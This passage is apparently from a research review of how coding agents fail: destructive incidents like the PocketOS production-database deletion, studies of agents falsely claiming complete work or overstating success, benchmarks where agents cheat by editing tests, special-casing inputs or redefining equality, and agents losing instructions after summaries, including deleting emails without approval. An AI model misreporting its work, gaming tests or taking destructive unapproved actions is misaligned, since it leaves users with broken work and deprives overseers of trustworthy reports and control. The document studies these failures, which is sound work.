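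Baumann and colleagues counted pushback after 46 of every 100 prompts. Tang and colleagues, who drew many of their command-line sessions from the same source, counted 5 breakdowns per 100 messages. Much of the gap comes from the definitions. Tang and colleagues treated a series of complaints about the same problem as one breakdown, and required evidence that the agent had departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. Baumann and colleagues counted any correction as pushback, and a user may correct the agent only because they have seen the result and now know what they want. The records are consistent with programmers' reports that an agent needs correcting half the time, but they don't show that it gets half of its work wrong.

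### Accidents that destroy data

The failures that worry people most hardly appear in these averages. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a service for building and hosting apps, wiped a production database, the one that a live product depends on, during a code freeze, when nobody should change the live system. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* mentions this case and another in which an agent deleted 87 tables in response to a warning about a database's structure. Prisma sells database software and uses the stories to promote it, so its list gives examples but doesn't show how typical they are.

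A case from April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer, PocketOS, and its hosting company published accounts. PocketOS makes booking, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms. Its founder reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) that an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored on the same volume. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, the agent was working on a staging environment, a copy for testing, and used an access token with permissions far beyond what that task required.

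The hosting company, Railway, confirmed the central fact. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reproduces the command, a single request to delete a storage volume. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* explains that the command did so much harm because deletions through Railway's programming interface took effect immediately, whereas users had 48 hours to reverse deletions made through its website. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

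The incident shows that an agent in a widely used product can destroy live data with a single request during a routine task. The customer and the host agree on this, though each had reasons to blame the other.

The case does not establish who or what was at fault. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that many people online blamed Crane. The agent sent the command, a token permitted it, and an interface carried it out at once. A change to any one of these would have prevented the immediate loss. The agent's written "confession" may describe the events correctly, but it is poor evidence of what caused them, because a model that has to explain its mistake composes an explanation from the record available to it.

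The incident also doesn't show how often such failures happen, or whether another model would have done the same with the same token. Further anecdotes don't settle either question. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds that September. Accidental deletions therefore continued after Railway's fix, but the report doesn't show whether they had become more or less common since April.

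Tang and colleagues' data include 11 cases of damage that was hard to reverse, very roughly one in 1,900 sessions. With so few cases, the range allowing for chance alone is about one in 1,000 to one in 3,700, and the automated judge's unreliable ratings of severity add further uncertainty. The cases also vary a lot. One agent finalised a software release without permission, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. A third changed a company's cloud settings in a way that, according to the developer, destroyed existing user data, and then nearly did it again. Wiped production databases must be much rarer than one in 1,900 sessions, but the logs are not enough to determine how much rarer.

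### How many clean runs rule out a rare failure

Programmers often answer such stories by saying that they have used an agent for months and nothing of the kind has happened. A simple calculation shows how much that is worth. Suppose that each run has a probability p of ending in a certain failure, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually ask which p would make that record only 5% likely:

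(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If it were any higher, n runs would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

A hundred clean runs, meaning runs without a failure, are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of 3%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. A programmer who runs 2,500 sessions a year would need 12 clean years to reach that number, and one clean year would rule out only rates above about one in 830.

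The same formula explains why experienced users disagree. If damage that is hard to reverse occurred in one session out of 1,900, about 59% of programmers would get through 1,000 sessions without it and the other 41% would experience it at least once, so they could give opposite reports that were both true.

The rule gives only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. It also assumes that the runs are independent and alike. Problems tend to persist within a repository, so 1,000 clean sessions on one project are weaker evidence than 1,000 spread over many. The agent must also stay the same, but commercial tools may change several times before anyone completes 30,000 runs. Most importantly, the runs must give the agent a chance to cause the failure. An agent in a sealed test environment with no access to live data could complete a million runs without deleting a production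 database, but those runs would not show what it might do with a token like the one at PocketOS.

Testers can reduce the number of runs they need by recreating the dangerous situation. Suppose an agent encounters a token with too many permissions in one session out of 200. To keep the overall rate of disaster below one in 10,000, the agent must misuse the token in at most 2% of those sessions. By the rule of three, 150 runs without misuse, each with such a token in reach, would be enough to show this, instead of 30,000 ordinary runs. This approach depends on knowing how often the situation arises in real work, and on tests realistic enough that the agent behaves as it would there.

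## Do coding agents misreport their own work and cheat on tests?

Programmers often complain that an agent called its work finished when it wasn't. This complaint is easier to check than most, because anyone can compare the agent's final report with the harness's record of what it did. Several research groups did so in 2026, and one set out to measure a pattern that a single heavy user had described in a blog post a few months earlier.

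### What one heavy user saw

The user was Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post in April 2026 for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He drew mostly on his work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In his experience, they stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, and often cheated on very hard tasks without making that clear. One agent ran a script to set up new development machines, saw errors in the output, and still told him the task was done. Another merged several approaches to an optimisation task and described how they differed, but didn't mention that one got its good score by blatant cheating. It acknowledged the cheating as soon as he asked.

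In Greenblatt's most detailed example, he asked Opus 4.5 to refactor a program (reorganise its code) so that it ran asynchronously, meaning it could switch to other work while waiting, and so that users could interrupt it at certain points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept calling the old ones. The agent also didn't add the interruption points or do any testing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When asked directly whether it had switched the program to asynchronous code, it said it hadn't. Greenblatt then told it to remove the old versions, but it did only part of the job and again didn't mention what it had left undone.

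Greenblatt could compare the code with the agent's report, so his account is good evidence that these things happened. As he points out, it is weaker evidence of how often they happen to other people, because he often runs agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks that are very hard, difficult to check and unlike typical software work. He saw cheating well over half the time on some kinds of task, but he expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary software to see much less of these problems.

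### How other users and laboratory staff replied

Redwood Research's post disputes the view that current models are "pretty aligned". A laboratory employee who sometimes describes them that way wrote one of the long replies to the post on the forum LessWrong. The employee accepted the post's description of the models' behavior and now thought the behavior more common than before, but objected that models could have turned out much worse. In the employee's view, they don't scheme against the people overseeing them or strategically hide their mistakes, and they generally admit a mistake when asked. The employee acknowledged that early versions of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, had in rare cases taken steps to conceal mistakes, but believed that the final version no longer did.

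Greenblatt agreed with much of this. The two hardly differ over whether agents oversell their work, so they would give a programmer the same advice about whether to trust an agent's report. They differ over how reassuring the absence of scheming is.

Another commenter wrote that several times a week Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, broke something and then called the newly failing test a "pre-existing failure", almost never checking whether it had failed before. Someone else found that Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released days after the post, was less likely than its predecessor to leave a task partly done. People who reply to a post about overselling have probably thought about the problem more than most users, so their stories are weak evidence of how common it is.

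### A test of whether agents describe their reviews accurately

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, created a set of tests called OverclaimBench to examine this complaint. They define overclaiming as an agent reporting work that its own record shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's motives or on whether the finished work is good.

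In each test, the researchers asked an agent to review a collection of files, write a one-page brief, and say how it scoped the review. They planted one to four defects in each collection.

| Review | Files | Example of a planted defect |
|---|---|---|
| Security of a billing service | 100 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Cloud infrastructure | 100 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
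| Whether to release a payments service | 221 | A request covering many accounts checks permission only for the first |
| Mathematical proofs | 240 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Planning a team's next work period | 519 | A backup job reports success while it fails |

Before testing any agent, the researchers confirmed that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files, and that it stopped reporting the defect once the defect was removed. They then ran eight proprietary models in their makers' own harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four models with downloadable weights in Claude Code. Each model did each review 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs in total. Every collection fits in each proprietary model's context window, so those agents didn't need to skip files to save space.

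A program measured which files each agent had read. It counted a file as "touched" if the output of the agent's tools included at least one line that occurs in no other file in the collection. Seeing the file's name in a list did not count.

If an agent had missed any files, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it unmentioned, or claimed a complete review. The judge saw the agent's final message, its saved report, and which files it had and hadn't touched. The researchers had it judge every incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts matched for 91% of those runs. Random variation in the judging therefore hardly affects the totals, though the judge could still make the same mistake every time.

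| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of reviews. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, or 55% of all reviews, the agent gave a misleading report, either claiming a complete review or not mentioning the untouched files. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 files and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

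Each of the twelve models misled the user in most of its incomplete reviews, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 always said something about how much it had reviewed, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of 100 runs. Grok-4.6 made that false claim in only 8 runs, but in 54 it didn't mention that its review was incomplete.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file, mainly because they had read less. Agents reported 83% of defects when all the relevant lines had reached them, and 2% when any of those lines had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But their users knew that part of the material remained unread, while a user who receives a false claim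 of a complete review has no reason to look further.

### Is reading every file a fair standard?

A person asked to write a one-page brief on 519 documents might well leave some unopened. An agent that searches for risky code and skips the rest may likewise be working sensibly, so the 67.9% figure is a poor measure of bad work.

The false claims are harder to excuse, because an agent could pass however little it read, as long as it disclosed that. In one proof review, Opus 5 read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, said which groups they came from, and named 113 unread proofs as the main gap. So the share of runs with a false claim, 35.9%, doesn't depend on whether a good reviewer would read everything. The unmentioned gaps are more debatable. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 files of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them. Some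 readers would take this statement as a claim to have read everything, and others wouldn't. Still, the omission is hard to defend because the prompt asked agents to say how they had scoped the review.

The standard is also too lenient, because a file counts as touched if the agent reads a single line of it. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read fewer than half of the lines. In one run that counted as complete, GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines.

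The percentages apply to hard reviews, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the scenarios mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

Small changes in the instructions also affected the results. In a further experiment, the researchers ran six of the models another 1,200 times. In half the runs, they told the agents to share the reading among subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), and in the other half to do everything alone. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. The misleading share of those incomplete reviews rose from 81% to 94%, but the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183.

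The instruction to work alone seems to have done more than prevent delegation. Opus 5 didn't delegate in the main experiment either, where it left 61 of 100 reviews incomplete. When the prompt told it to do all the work itself, it left only 28 incomplete. The researchers didn't set out to make this comparison, and the other five models changed less, but it suggests that a single sentence can make some agents read much more.

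### False claims in reports from real sessions

OverclaimBench covers one kind of task that researchers designed. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reports that agents gave real users. They randomly sampled sessions from SWE-chat, the collection of recorded sessions in public repositories, and picked one report from each. One researcher compared the claims in 435 reports with the records of the work that preceded each report, and another verified the results.

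The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37%. Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 two, and 57 three or more. The rate was lower for individual claims. They tested a detector on 2,356 of the claims, and its published scores imply that about one in five was unfaithful.

In this study, a claim is unfaithful if it contradicts the record or goes further than the record supports. This definition is broader than OverclaimBench's definition of overclaiming. It covers a report of a list with "infinite scroll" when the page had a "Load more" button. A claim can also be unfaithful even if it later turns out to be true.

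Yang and colleagues studied the kinds of false claims agents make by examining 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The claims came from the misreports in Tang and colleagues' logs, where misreports made up 22.58% of the visible breakdowns. Some claims fall into more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
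| Overstated success | 69.3% | Promised a plugin would start normally after testing it only with a stand-in for the real service |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Said the number of to-do items had risen from 6 to 14 when it was 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Named one audio component as the cause of silence without isolating it |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | Called a new fix live when the health check described the previous version |

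Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) were wrong about whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what that action had changed. Inventions such as "I ran the tests" therefore seem to be a small part of the problem. Far more often, the agent had done real work but overstated the result. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and wrote "Done". It had uploaded the changes to the wrong repository, so the proposal that the user wanted to update still lacked them. A user who checked only that the tests had passed would have believed the report. However, these figures cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent conceded, and an invented action may be harder to notice than a feature that doesn't work.

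Correcting a false claim took a median of three further messages from the user and under six minutes of recorded agent activity. A few long cases raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes.

There is no single figure for how often coding agents misreport their work in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues found misreporting in 37% of reports, with one report per session. In Tang and colleagues' logs, users objected to a misreport in at most 18% of sessions, about half that rate. The two studies used different definitions and partly different sessions, but the gap suggests that many false claims pass without complaint. Both figures come largely from people who let researchers see their work, so the rate inside companies could be higher or lower.

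### Cheating on tests that no honest solution can pass

Agents can also mislead users through the code itself. In test gaming, an agent makes the checks pass without doing what the task asks, for example by deleting a failing test. This is hard to measure on normal tasks because someone has to read the code to tell whether a pass came from a real solution or a trick.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by giving agents tasks that they could pass only by cheating. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks and, in some, changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if a function should return 4 for a given input, the altered test might require 5. In other tasks, they kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it. They told agents to follow the written instructions, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and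 not to modify the tests. An agent that does as it is told will fail every task, so its cheating rate is the share of tasks it passes.

Some agents passed by editing the tests despite the ban. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer, or that counted how many times the test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly. Some redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

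The 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that cheating rates varied greatly with the tasks, the instructions, and whether the model could ask for human help. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks from real software projects and 2.9% of a comparable set of short programming puzzles. On puzzles with contradictory tests, strict instructions to stop and report a bad test cut its cheating from 92% to 1%. On the tasks from software projects, letting it hand a flawed task back to a human cut its cheating from 54% to 9%. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

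Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran similar tests on newer models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test and was told not to cheat to pass it. Working alone, GPT-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, it cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Without that sentence, agents in a team whose record of past work was still empty cheated in 4 of 68 cases. Many real projects work as the added sentence describes, since a team may accept code largely because it passes the tests.

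Examples set by other agents had a stronger effect. When GPT-5.6-luna agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat in the shared record, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat there still cheated. An honest teammate's warning about the faulty test reduced cheating, but less so once the record showed an accepted cheat.

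Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When shown a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in another 2026 study that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so whether Anthropic's models are more honest about tests than others may depend on the setting as well as the version. *CheatBench* (2026) reports that cheating remains common among leading models in coding, mathematical research, professional work and visual tasks.

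These tests show that some current agents will cheat when a test is wrong, even when the instructions forbid it. They don't show how often agents cheat in daily work, which also depends on how often they meet a test they can't pass honestly. If one task in 50 contained such a test, an agent that cheats on 7% of them would cheat on about one task in 700, while one that cheats on 44%, as GPT-5.6-luna did after the added sentence, would cheat on about one in 110. Nobody has measured the true share of such tasks, but the faulty tests that Dan and colleagues found in SWE-Bench Pro suggest that it isn't negligible.

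ImpossibleBench also doesn't measure whether agents disclose their cheating, which is part of Greenblatt's complaint. An agent that special-cases a test gets the same score whether it admits this or hides it. The difference is large for users, who can act on an admission in seconds.

### Whether a second model catches the problem

Greenblatt found that asking another AI to review the work helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer too. Reviewers did better when he told them what kind of cheating to look for.

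Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a coding agent's report and the record of its work, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of them. A version that worked through the claims using the study's categories caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the categories may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers caution that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

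Cheating is harder to catch on larger tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors in 2025 caught 86 to 89% of cheating on the short puzzles, but only 42 to 65% on the larger software tasks. Newer monitors are probably better, but they have to check longer and more complicated work.

### What the laboratories measure

Laboratories publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and safety test results, and these cards now cover misreporting. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic. Both companies treat the problem as real, and OpenAI's inclusion of coding traffic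 matters because few outsiders can study ordinary use directly.

Greenblatt doubts that such measurements reflect what heavy users experience. The system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had led him to expect much better behavior than he saw. He suggests that his unusual tasks explain part of the gap, and that Anthropic may have tuned its models to do well on its own measures. He also argues that a fixed set of tests becomes easier as models improve, while users move on to harder tasks where misreporting is more common. If so, a laboratory could report steady progress while users with the hardest tasks saw little improvement.

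One measure in Anthropic's own card supports his caution. As Redwood Research points out in its post, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models, although Anthropic described the model as its best-aligned so far on essentially every dimension it could measure.

### Why agents might do it

Greenblatt guesses that training rewards models for appearing to succeed. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If a task is hard to check, the grader may give the same score to finished work and to unfinished work with a convincing report. Writing a convincing report takes less effort than finishing the work, so training could gradually favor it. The model could learn this without planning to deceive anyone, and Greenblatt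 doesn't think it has such a plan.

Smyth and colleagues consider this explanation alongside a slightly different one. The training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so training never included false reports to correct. Models would then make false reports only on longer and more tedious tasks. If graders reward false reports, developers need graders that inspect the agent's record. If the training tasks were too easy, developers need to add tasks on which models sometimes report work they haven't done.

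Some evidence suggests that training contributes to misreporting. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's conclusion that an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. The new training may have failed, or it may have helped with impossible tasks but not with long ones. We can't tell which without a version of the same models trained without it.

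Other causes could contribute. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its context window ran out, as if to finish before the harness had to shorten the conversation. An agent can also repeat a subagent's false report without detecting that it is false. The sentences added in experiments by Vaid and by Smyth and colleagues show that wording can change how often the same model cheats or skips files. But wording can only bring out tendencies the model already has, so these results don't rule out training as the source.

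Agents readily admit the truth when asked, which is a clue to why they misreport their work. In the refactoring example, the agent could tell that it hadn't made the switch, so its first report probably wasn't due to missing information. But the direct question may have prompted it to check something it hadn't considered before. To settle the cause, a laboratory would have to train two models that differ only in their grader, one that sees only the final report and one that also checks the record, and compare the models' reports on the same long tasks.

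### Whether the problem is going away

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that by April 2027 the behavior he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone by then. Both predictions apply to tasks as hard for the new models as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thought similar behavior was very likely to persist on tasks where even experts struggle to judge the result.

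The evidence so far is mixed. Opus 5 and Fable 5, both newer than the models he used, falsely claimed complete reviews in 36 and 39 of 100 runs on OverclaimBench, so overclaiming had not disappeared by September 2026. Opus 5.5's clean record in Vaid's experiments is more encouraging, but those experiments used small programming problems with a single faulty test. Neither result shows whether his predictions were right, because neither set of tasks resembles the long, loosely specified projects on which he saw the worst behavior.

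## Do agents ignore instructions in long sessions, and do the usual remedies help?

Programmers often say that an agent loses track of the task as a session grows and ignores their written rules. Both happen, and broken constraints were the most common kind of breakdown in Tang and colleagues' logs. But an agent can miss an instruction for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Sometimes the cause is outside the model, as with the caching bug in Claude Code that looked like forgetfulness to users.

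### Instructions spread over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested what happens when a user reveals a task piece by piece. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including code, database queries and arithmetic, and split each into short pieces. A simulated user then gave a model at most one piece per message. For comparison, they also gave the model the original instruction, or a list of all the pieces, in a single message. They tested 15 models and ran each combination of model, instruction and format ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations.

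When the pieces arrived one at a time, scores fell by 39% on average. When models received the same pieces in a single list, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same instruction more than doubled. The same model may therefore do excellent work on a request in one such conversation and very poor work on the same request in another.

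These conversations were short, and scores dropped even when the user needed only two messages, so length can't be the main cause. The models tended to answer before they had the whole request, fill the gaps with guesses, and then build on their own wrong answers. The researchers also tested two models on translation, where scores didn't drop, probably because the models could translate each new batch of sentences separately.

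Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models misunderstand what the user means in these conversations, rather than losing any ability. If they are right, a programmer gains more from stating the whole request clearly than from switching to a more capable model.

The effect has shrunk only slightly since 2025. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Results improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10 to 20%.

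Coding agents can read files and run tests, which might help them recover from a wrong guess. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 programming tasks, either with the full description at the start or with a simulated senior developer who began with a vague request, inspected the code, and added requirements one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with the full description and 26.7% with the simulated developer. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, but the weaker Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21.3% to 18.8%.

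Another model classified the causes of 287 failed runs. About a third of the causes it assigned were forgotten requirements, and another third were technical mistakes. About 12% were requirements that the simulated developer never mentioned, so the agents weren't responsible for the whole drop.

More messages can also help an agent whose first request was incomplete, even if it would have done better with everything at the start. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven newer agents on fixing bugs for a simulated user who was often vague or wrong about the cause. After one message, the best agent, Claude Fable 5.1, had solved 31.9% of the 72 tasks. By the eighth message, GPT-6 Astra had solved 81.9%. These figures don't show how the same agents would have done with a complete description, so we can't tell from them whether the gap in SWE-INTERACT has closed.

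### Long text, many steps and early mistakes

The usual explanation for why agents forget instructions is that the instructions compete for attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs different parts of its input as it writes. As a session grows, an early rule competes with more text. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that models became less likely to follow rules against doing something as a conversation went on, but kept following rules to always do something. The paper attributes this mainly to competition for attention and suggests that examples also play a part. Each reply that follows an "always" rule gives the model an example to copy, but a reply that follows a rule against bullet points leaves no visible trace of the rule.

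Rules also interfere with each other. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay and found that they followed the whole set less often as the number of rules grew. Part of that decline would happen even if the rules didn't affect each other. A model that follows each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all 10 rules about 90% of the time but all 160 only about 20%. A programmer with a very long list of rules should expect some rule to be broken in most sessions, even if the model rarely breaks any particular one.

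Long tasks usually involve both more text and more steps, and *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured the two effects separately in decision-making tasks. Each time the number of dependent steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36%. Adding filler text lowered success overall but didn't make this decline significantly steeper. Compressing the context did make it steeper, with each doubling halving the odds. The number of steps therefore seems to matter more than the amount of text, at least in those tasks. Length itself does hurt some models' performance. In *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark for building web pages through conversation, Claude-4-Sonnet improved with a smaller context but remained far below its single-message results.

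The number of steps matters partly because agents have to work with their own earlier mistakes. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when they extended a correct reference program than when they kept building on their own code. The weaker agents tended to miss early requirements, while the strongest more often failed to make corrections or broke something that had worked.

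Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, tested current models on 69 projects of 5 to 15 steps, where each step started from the code the agent had left after the previous one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in 18.5% of its attempts. This doesn't show that it got worse as the work went on, because the projects average about eight steps, and an agent with a constant 81% chance of passing each step would complete eight in a row 0.81⁸ = 18.5% of the time.

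### What summaries leave out

Instructions can also disappear when the harness summarises a long conversation. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, using long tasks, some of which came with three rules against cheating. The harness instructed the model to keep the user's constraints, but the first summary still left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

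The researchers also examined 44 real sessions from SWE-chat, in which users had given 269 instructions before a summary.

| Kind of instruction | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |
| All instructions | 19% |

An agent can often work out what it was building by rereading its files, but it can't recover an instruction like "don't touch the payment code" from them if the user gave it only in the conversation. This may explain why benchmarks don't detect lost instructions. For two models with context windows of about a million tokens, task scores hardly changed when the harness summarised the conversation earlier and more often, because the scores mostly measured the finished product.

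A missing rule doesn't always lead to a violation. In the runs that Salle and colleagues studied, cheating began before the first summary, so lost rules can't have started it. But *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a case where losing a rule seems to have mattered. A user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. The agent obeyed until a summary dropped that condition. When the user then asked it to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

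### Whether agents follow written rules

Many teams protect lasting instructions by putting them in a rule file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of each session. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions to see how well agents follow such files. The rule was to begin every new or changed function with a particular comment. Agents never wrote the comment without the file, but when it was present, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the comment in roughly 60 to 68% of functions in the main tests.

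McMillan also tested common advice about these files. Making the file longer (from 25 to 500 lines), moving the rule within it, adding more files, and including a contradictory rule all had no detectable effect on compliance. The task mattered much more. Agents complied in 84% of functions when they built a button and 45% when they reorganised a sidebar. Within a session, the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function. At that rate, an agent that starts at 80% compliance would be at about 69% ten functions later. The decline was uneven and differed between tasks. McMillan noticed it only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test.

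Rule files still seem better than chat messages for lasting instructions. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) found that compliance with rules in repository files fell less over successive messages than compliance with rules in the user's messages. Agents also had more trouble following a changed rule than a new one, perhaps because the old version remained in the conversation.

Agents break some rules because they never read them. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether agents obey open-source projects' policies on AI-written contributions. Agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. When the researchers quoted the rule in the prompt, three of the four agents disclosed their use of AI more often, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 77% of the time. Quoting hardly helped with rules that required the agent to refuse the work or hand it over.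 GPT-5.5 refused in 10% of cases, and the others never did. These rules conflicted with the user's request, so they are a much harder test than a rule about comments.

### Whether rule files improve the work

An agent can follow a rule file without producing better code. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had written rule files. Model-generated files made no significant difference to success rates but raised costs by 20 to 23%. On the smaller projects, developer-written files raised success rates by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%.

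The agents did follow the files. They used the tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains some of the extra cost. But project overviews, a popular part of such files, didn't help them find the relevant code sooner. The researchers recommend leaving out model-generated files and including only what an agent can't learn from the project, such as unusual conventions. The models they tested are now about a year old, and they didn't measure whether the code suited the team's style, which is often the purpose of a rule file.

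A newer experiment shows that following instructions can also do harm. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave a 278-word rule file to four agents working on small projects. The share of hidden tests passed changed by less than 2.5 points for three agents, but fell from 99.0% to 67.7% for Codex. The file told agents to do exactly what the task asked, and also to add idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request. The tasks didn't ask for these keys, but Codex made them mandatory and failed tests that the other agents passed. Each agent ran only once per condition, and the worst failures came from four projects, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

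*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which agents followed outdated instruction files even when the code contradicted them. It also reports that adding one sentence fixed this.

### Fresh sessions, plans and reviewers

Programmers often start a new session when an agent seems lost. Laban and Hayashi recommend first asking the model to gather all the requirements into one message, and their results support this. The table gives GPT-4o's average scores on four kinds of task.

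| How the model received the requirements | Score |
|---|---|
| All in one message, at the start of a new conversation | 90.9 |
| One at a time, then all repeated in a final message | 76.6 |
| One at a time, with all earlier ones repeated in each message | 65.3 |
| One at a time | 59.1 |

Repeating the requirements helped, but less than starting again with the same information. The old conversation, including its wrong answers, seems to have worsened the model's performance even after it had all the information it needed. GPT-4o is an old model and was tested here without a repository, so starting again could help a current coding agent less. A new session can also lose useful findings that the agent never saved to a file.

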